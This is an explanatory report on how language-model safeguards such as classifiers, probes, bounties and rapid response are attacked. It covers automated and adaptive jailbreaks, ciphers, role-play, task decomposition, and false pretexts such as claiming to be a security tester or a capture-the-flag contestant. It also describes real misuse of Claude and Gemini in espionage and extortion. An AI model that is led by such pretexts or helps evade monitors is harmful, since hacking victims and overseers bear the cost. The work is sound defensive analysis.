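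These figures measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, which may differ from how long the prompt worked. Large families also tend to span more time because they have more chances to include an early or late prompt. Some prompts spread privately first. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts in public, to avoid detection, and that family took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

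Shen and colleagues also ran 55 prompts from the larger families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. These are the shares of forbidden questions that each version answered:

| Version | Asked plainly | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered many plain questions because the test included mild subjects, such as legal and financial advice, that OpenAI's rules restricted at the time. The share it answered hardly changed, so OpenAI had not made the model more cautious about the subjects themselves. The November version seems to have recognised the jailbreaks by their wording, since it refused even to add one and one when the question came with a blocked prompt.

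Rewording the prompts defeated much of this protection. Random typing errors in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, and attackers usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a blocked prompt's original rate. The patch still had some value, because even with the most effective kind of rewording, the average prompt worked only 38.8% of the time, well below the June rate and slightly less often than a plain request.

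The study offers little evidence that a fixed model steadily gets easier to break, since the newest families of prompts were not necessarily more effective than the older ones. However, the best prompts already worked almost every time on the March version, which left little room for improvement.

### How constitutional classifiers work

A patch that recognises known wording will always be behind the attackers. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers instead learn from a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

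A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases these, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses another AI system to invent new attacks. The training data also includes harmless requests from contractors, so that the classifiers don't learn to block every mention of chemistry. To cover a new threat, the company can change the list and repeat the process without first collecting real examples.

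Sharma and colleagues used this material to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier examines the request and also learns to block attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unreadable on its own. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Honest users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it.

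### The 2025 prototype and public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting people to jailbreak it. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

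The researchers traced one report of an apparently successful jailbreak to a software error, which had sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A good classifier is of limited use if the product around it has such a fault, so testers need to attack the whole system.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. An improved version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost by 23.7%. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The most successful approaches included ciphers,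 role-play and harmless substitutes for the names of chemicals, all of which were already familiar.

The company deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, so the late successes are a small example of how safeguards weaken without updates. The attackers also had the advantage of feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone making a real weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. But a determined group would have longer than the week the participants were given.

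### The cheaper 2026 version

Attackers could get past the first classifiers by scattering harmful information through a longer text, or by having the model call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings", which looked harmless when read without the request. Such tricks made the model less capable. On a hard science exam, one cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

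*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the old design with three that examine the request and answer together. Testers again tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and the researchers counted a serious break when one method got at least six of them answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Attempts | Serious breaks | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
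|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| The same, behind a smaller classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| The same, behind a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design makes it cheap. It takes the numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing and adds them up with different weights:

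probe score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Each *a* is one of the model's internal values, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. In the paper's example, which uses an open-weight model, the calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Training the probe is difficult because each exchange is labelled only as a whole, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared paragraph. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

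When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to the separate classifier, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic says the whole system needs about 1% more computing power.

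Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this last design and found one serious break, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. One break is too few to show that the design is stronger than the old one. If the two were equally weak and each attempt were independent, testers would still have found at most one break about 12% of the time. The three new designs together give firmer evidence of improvement, with 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. However, the testers missed some universal jailbreaks of the third design in the table, which experts outside the bounty programme found with automated tools.

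Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the old design in the table already had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the new architecture. The rate is also an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so a working biologist could get refusals far more often.

### An automated attack on the classifiers

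UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The only feedback the attack needs is whether the classifier blocked each attempt. Developing a jailbreak took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the input classifier for GPT-5. The jailbreaks worked on biology questions that the attack had not used during its search. With some basic extra prompting, answers from Anthropic's system averaged 68% on a checklist of technical details.

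These prices make the attack look easier than it is. They exclude months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after 100 flags, an attacker without that exemption would go through about 3,300 accounts.

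AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not stop the attack, because attackers can use it to search for new weaknesses after each improvement. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both added specific measures against the attack before AISI published it. The attack still worked when Zhu and colleagues tried it later, but they tested only Anthropic's classifier, so their result doesn't show whether the company would have noticed the search.

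### Repairs after release

*Rapid response* means waiting for new jailbreaks to appear and then blocking them quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) recommends that the developer take a few examples of a new attack, have an AI model generate many similar ones, and retrain a filter on all of them. In the paper's tests, this substantially reduced the success of both the original attacks and unfamiliar variants, and the filter refused only modestly more harmless requests. The generated examples were important for blocking variants, which OpenAI's 2023 patch did poorly. A hurried patch can still disrupt harmless use, as Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 did by blocking more ordinary coding requests than before.

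A developer can respond only to attacks it knows about. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on past traffic to find jailbreaks that its live classifiers missed. It also has a standing bounty programme that pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks of its released systems. The programme also tests whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attempts. Anthropic has used a similar programme to test classifiers before releasing them.

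Bounties can buy a lot of testing for little money. The 2025 public challenge paid $55,000 in prizes for about 3,700 hours of work, roughly $15 an hour, and most participants won nothing. But bounties attract only people willing to tell the developer what they found.

Government testing institutes can work more closely with a company. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began attacking the biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. The two teams met about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, while others revealed faults in the product's configuration, such as routes that let harmful text in or out unchecked.

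By the end of this period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have banned an ordinary user who set off as many warnings.

CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with prompt injection, could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Ordinary software flaws often have a specific cause that engineers can remove. Jailbreaks are harder to fix because many exploit abilities that developers want to keep.

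### Adaptive tests of published defences

Researchers often test a new defence on a collection of old jailbreaks, which shows little about how it would fare against someone trying to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated search, attacker models that learned from their results, and a contest with more than 500 people.

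| How the defence works | Name | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trains the model on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
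| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Filters text with a separate model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Runs a hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

These results differ greatly from the earlier ones. Known attacks on MetaSecAlign, for instance, had succeeded 2% of the time, but on a selection of cases the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This is good evidence that a defence's score against old attacks can be almost meaningless.

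The study by Nasr and colleagues is weaker evidence about the safeguards on a current frontier model. Ten of its 12 tests concerned prompt injection, and only the tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers concerned jailbreaks. It did not test constitutional classifiers. Most of the filters were small models, and the automated attacker had access to their confidence scores, which a commercial service would normally hide. The researchers also deliberately allowed themselves a lot of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

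### Theoretical limits

Several theoretical papers argue that some weaknesses will remain however much developers improve their methods. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Safety training reduces the weight of the bad part, α, but not to zero. Text that is more typical of the bad part then shifts the model towards it. In a simplified version, each sentence of the prompt is *r* times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good one, and after *n* such sentences:

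odds of bad behaviour = α ÷ (1 − α) × *r*ⁿ

If α is one in a million and *r* is 2, the odds are about even after 20 sentences and more than 1,000 to one after 30. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only ten more sentences.

The result assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture, that the two parts differ enough, and that the user can enter a long enough prompt. It proves that a successful prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. It also covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer.

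Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter cannot distinguish a weapon recipe from a poem if the model encrypts its answer in a way that only the user can undo. This assumes that the model can encrypt reliably and that the service lets unreadable text through, but a developer can block such text, since few honest users need it. The paper's other main argument, which is harder to answer, is that a user can combine several permitted answers into a forbidden result, as in the decomposition attacks described earlier. Blocking every answer that could contribute would make the model much less useful.

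*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses time-lock puzzles to prove a limit on filters that examine only the prompt. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. An attacker can hide a harmful request in one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

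The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, because developers want filters that add little delay or cost. But the proof constructs a particular model that is vulnerable to the attack, and does not show that every model is. It also covers only filters without access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic's probe has that access and can keep checking after the model has decoded a request, so the theorem leaves open whether the probe would work.

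### Whether higher costs are enough

None of these results prevents developers from making jailbreaks expensive. What matters to an attacker is the cost of each use, which one can write as:

cost per use = *F* ÷ *k* + *m*

The average cost per use of a jailbreak is *F*/*k* + *m*, where *F* is the cost of finding it, *k* is how many times people can use it before the developer blocks it, and *m* is the extra cost of each use, such as a new account. If a hypothetical jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and an extra $5 per use, the average is $15 over 1,000 uses, but $505 if the developer blocks it after 20. Stronger classifiers raise *F*, rapid response lowers *k*, and bans and identity checks raise *m*. A developer with a strong classifier but slow repairs may therefore deter fewer people than the effort needed to break the classifier suggests.

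The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also fall. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for one person, but if 100 people share the result, it averages about four minutes each. A program that automates the search can reduce the effort again for every later model. Davies expects attacks to become more complex wherever dedicated attackers keep trying. Attackers can still switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak if it is capable enough for their purpose.

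How hard a safeguard must be to break depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. A fraudster who expects to make $200 from each victim will not pay $505 for each use, so even an imperfect safeguard can make the crime unprofitable. A group that wants to kill many people is not limited by profit, and a few thousand dollars is unlikely to stop it. A safeguard that takes specialists weeks to break under monitoring may stop it, because the group may not have anyone with the skills and the developer has time to notice the attempts.

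## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreak severity

People can agree that a jailbreak works but disagree about how much harm it makes possible. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, to give developers and governments common terms for such disagreements.

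### From release to shutdown

In the month before it released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. SC Media reported that a private bug bounty had drawn 2,000 submissions but no jailbreaks. Trajectory Labs, however, put the same safeguards around the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and, after five days of work with custom software, got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's safety document and reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

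Pliny the Liberator claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch, with screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of these answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also argued that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal and had not disabled the separate classifiers. Three weeks later, Anthropic published a broader definition of a jailbreak than this argument implied, covering the bypass of any safeguard, including refusal training. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the model's restriction on cyberattacks as broken.

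The shutdown followed a separate report by researchers at Amazon. According to CNAS, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department used national security export controls against the company on Friday 12 June. The department's directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. No government had previously used such powers to restrict an AI model.

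The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison (2026) described running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

### What the Amazon technique unlocked

Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, gives the most detailed public account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shared the researchers' paper with her privately. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when they asked it to do that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn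 its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic describes the result a little differently and acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions could fit the same script, because a good test of a repair triggers the flaw in the old version of a program but not in the new one, so it can also serve as a first step towards an exploit. Neither account mentions ransomware, malware or an attack on a real network.

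Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. This is good evidence that the outputs gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could make Fable 5 do. Many models can find flaws that are already public, and planted flaws may also be easy to find, so the comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 might have found if asked to fix code with a subtle, unknown flaw. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, but the only tests it described used the flaws in the report.

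### The government's concern and the critics

The government gave few public details. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. CNAS quotes the administration as attributing the report of a jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner".

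Officials had some reason to act before they knew more. Anthropic described the model underneath Fable 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and it warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If Amazon had found one, spending a week on technical review could have been dangerous. However, a ban on foreign nationals was a strange remedy, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

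Anthropic complied but objected that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop all releases of frontier models. The company supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that it does so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", CyberScoop reported. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the number of signatures is weak evidence on the technical question. She said that Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In her view, Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, and removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

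Others doubted the government's motives. Senator Mark Warner said the administration had made no secret of its hostility to Anthropic, and accused it of weakening other export controls. Willison quoted an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude that stopped officials feeling dismissed might settle the matter.

### The new classifier and the model's return

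The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train its new classifier. The block rate of over 99% applies only to the Amazon technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles new variants. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, which harmed defenders in the way Moussouris had predicted. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI tried the safeguards from before and after the change and judged both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to tell how much safer the suspension made the model.

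### How the safety margin changes the meaning of a bypass

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems as a test, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block |
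| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, investigating an attack | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a precaution. This safety margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

A wide margin can lead to more reports of jailbreaks while making each report less alarming. Suppose a classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100. A plain request for an exploit scores 80, a request to check code for flaws scores 40, and a certain rewording lowers either score by 30. A developer that blocks scores above 60 will let the reworded exploit request through at 50. A more cautious developer that blocks scores above 30 will still stop it, but will let through the reworded code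 check at 10. Someone can then truthfully announce a bypass of the second system, although it unlocked only a request that the first developer never blocked.

Anthropic placed the Amazon technique inside this margin. Most of what the researchers got fits there, because Anthropic classes fixing known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But it classes writing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The single exploit demonstration seems to have gone beyond the margin, even if much weaker models could have written the exploit.

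The developer also decides where to put the margin, and Anthropic soon began to change its restrictions. In August the company reported that an update had cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In September it announced that anyone could use the new Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to develop exploits. It expected its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often for users of its programming tool. Anthropic still does not let Fable 5.1 search compiled programs, the form in which attackers often have to study software they did not write. But less than three months after the shutdown, the company was openly offering most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a workaround to get.

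### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has four axes. The first two measure what the attacker gains, and the other two measure how quickly a jailbreak could become a practical problem:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
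| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and is separate from ease of weaponization, which concerns skill at prompting AI models. A jailbreak could be very hard to use and still give an expert hacker a new capability. Capability gain is also lower if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.

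The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can't lower the provisional level but can raise it, for example if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon or if it becomes more dangerous when an attacker combines it with others. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without working out the other three scores.

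Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The total score would still have depended on the other axes, so a secret jailbreak that worked only on Log4Shell would have scored much lower than a public one that worked on many kinds of flaw. The assessor could still have raised the lower score, because Anthropic lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

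If someone uses a jailbreak to make a current model find the same flaw, the model's output is the same but the rating is CJS-0. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

This is a reasonable way to judge the output, but it can understate the power of the technique. A responsible researcher might demonstrate a powerful jailbreak on an old flaw to avoid creating a new danger, and the demonstration would score zero. The Amazon technique would also be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. A fair assessor would also have to try the technique on problems that other models cannot solve.

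Because this scale compares a jailbreak with what is already available, a rival company's release of an equally capable model with poor safeguards would make every jailbreak of Fable 5 less severe on the scale, even though Fable 5 would be no safer.

### Who decides the score

The draft leaves open who should judge capability gain, the axis that can determine the rating by itself. For now, researchers send suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic, which reviews them. Anthropic has an interest in a low score, because a high one could alarm customers or lead to another government order, and fixing the jailbreak may mean blocking more harmless requests. The rule against lowering a provisional level helps only if the assessor scores the axes honestly.

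Outside partners could provide some check. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and Amazon's researchers have already shown they will report a problem. But those three companies also offer Claude to their cloud customers, so they aren't impartial either.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run the process. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from different companies and rate it on four axes: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agent tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could get or reproduce it. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for long tasks, which matter a great deal in hacking. A government assessor might be less inclined to excuse a company's product, but Warner's criticism shows that people would question the assessor's motives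 too. Either kind of rating would be easier to check if the assessor published which models it compared and on which problems.

### The later record

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, uses the scale's terms and reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than Anthropic made in June, when it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use, so a universal jailbreak that only a few experts knew how to use might not be rated critical.

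Outside tests of Fable 5.1 were fairly reassuring. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make it reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, one of which was permitted repair work. In the other ten, they had split the task into innocent-looking requests. Four of the ten led to a working exploit with help from a weaker model. In one of these, which targeted Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the parts and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack.

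Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well on their own, which would make the capability gain zero. Testing this prediction would be a good first task for an independent assessor.

The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got useful answers to only two of 200 questions, both dual-use. In a separate test on code with known flaws, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but not to produce a working exploit. Anthropic's current rules allow such demonstrations.

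No other company or government appears to have adopted the scale, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised version. No one appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and FAR.AI found none in its search with fixed attacks. These results may not hold for later versions of the model. Fable 5.1 was much easier to persuade than Fable 5 in Franco's tests, although the two were about equally robust on cybersecurity under Anthropic's own automated attacks.

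## Use by criminals and state-backed hackers

Developers have caught criminals and government hackers using their models in real attacks, though usually not the newest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

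Attackers get help from AI by four main routes:

| Route | What it gets the attacker past | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a hosted model | Refusals and classifiers | Spies who told Claude they were security testers |
| Stolen or resold access | Identity checks, bills and bans | An activist who ran a month of attacks on other people's accounts |
| An open-weight model | The developer's control, and also refusals if someone has removed them | Gangs that use older DeepSeek models |
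| Ordinary use | Nothing, because no safeguard blocks the request | An Iranian group that looked up official email addresses |

Many attackers combine these routes. In June 2025, Google found the Russian government-backed group APT28 using malware in Ukraine that prompted an open-weight Qwen model, hosted online, to write commands for collecting documents. The group probably used stolen credentials to reach the model. It may not have needed a jailbreak, because an office administrator could have asked for similar commands.

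### Data extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped the criminal break into networks, choose which data to steal, work out how much to demand and write the ransom notes. The criminal's standing instructions to the model described all this as authorised security testing.

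A person closely directed that campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated one, which the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

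The operators used false authority, telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also used decomposition. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and it kept track of the overall plan outside the conversations.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as using a flaw to break in or deciding what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. Because the estimate measures labour, it understates the importance of the operators' decisions, such as choosing a ministry as a target, which takes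 little time but determines the operation's purpose.

Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its output. They relied mostly on standard security-testing programs that anyone can download, and focused their own work on connecting these to the model.

The deception worked long enough for the hackers to start the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. Monitoring detected the misuse that refusal training had failed to prevent, but only after the hackers had entered several networks.

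Outside specialists questioned the evidence. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised this omission. Anthropic also did not explain how it concluded that a state was behind the campaign. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more cooperation from the model than everyone else.

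Later tests by Kothamasu and colleagues make the cooperation more plausible, since splitting up harmful tasks got leading agents to do work they usually refused. The 80% to 90% estimate is still hard to assess because Anthropic has not published the records behind it.

### Competition entrants and students

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an unusually clear case of a real attacker getting past a refusal. It reports that a hacker with links to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini refused. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, in which people practise breaking into systems set up for the purpose, and got useful help. The hacker reportedly kept using this pretext for several weeks.

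An Iranian state-sponsored group known as TEMP.Zagros or MuddyWater told Gemini that it was a student finishing a university project, or that it was writing a paper on cybersecurity. When the group asked for help with a program, it pasted in code that exposed the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its operations.

Google shut down the accounts and other resources both attackers were using, and used what it had learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model. It acknowledges that the competition questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. State-backed groups were still trying such pretexts in 2026. Google found that one, which it calls UNC2814, posed as a security expert when prompting Gemini.

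### Requests that no safeguard blocks

Many of the requests hackers make are too ordinary for a model to refuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* gives examples from early 2026 of requests that a salesperson could also make. The Iranian group APT42 used AI to find official email addresses and research organisations' business partners so that it could approach its targets with a believable story. A North Korean group had Gemini summarise public information about valuable targets.

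Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies under false identities. Claude was helping with job applications and ordinary programming. The work was fraudulent because of who was being paid, which no single request would reveal.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May, Google was describing a shift to AI use on an industrial scale. That month it also announced the first zero-day exploit (a program that attacks a previously unknown flaw) that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. The case shows that AI can help criminals with difficult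 work, but not that anyone jailbroke a model, since the attacker could have used an open one.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was finding the automated style of the espionage campaign among many kinds of attacker. These are four of its cases:

| Operators | Targets | Reported results | Access to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Not stated |
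| Chinese-speaking spies, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data, control of a retailer's systems, and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency | Accounts that Anthropic later banned |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Companies, including an airline and an energy company | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company | Banned accounts and stolen keys |
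| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Access to at least 14, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | Stolen keys |

AI mainly saved these attackers labour. The Russian-speaking group had agents test its malicious software against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The Chinese-speaking group ran a continuous search for flaws in network equipment, which found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic judges that most of the methods were familiar, although the activist exploited an undocumented WordPress flaw.

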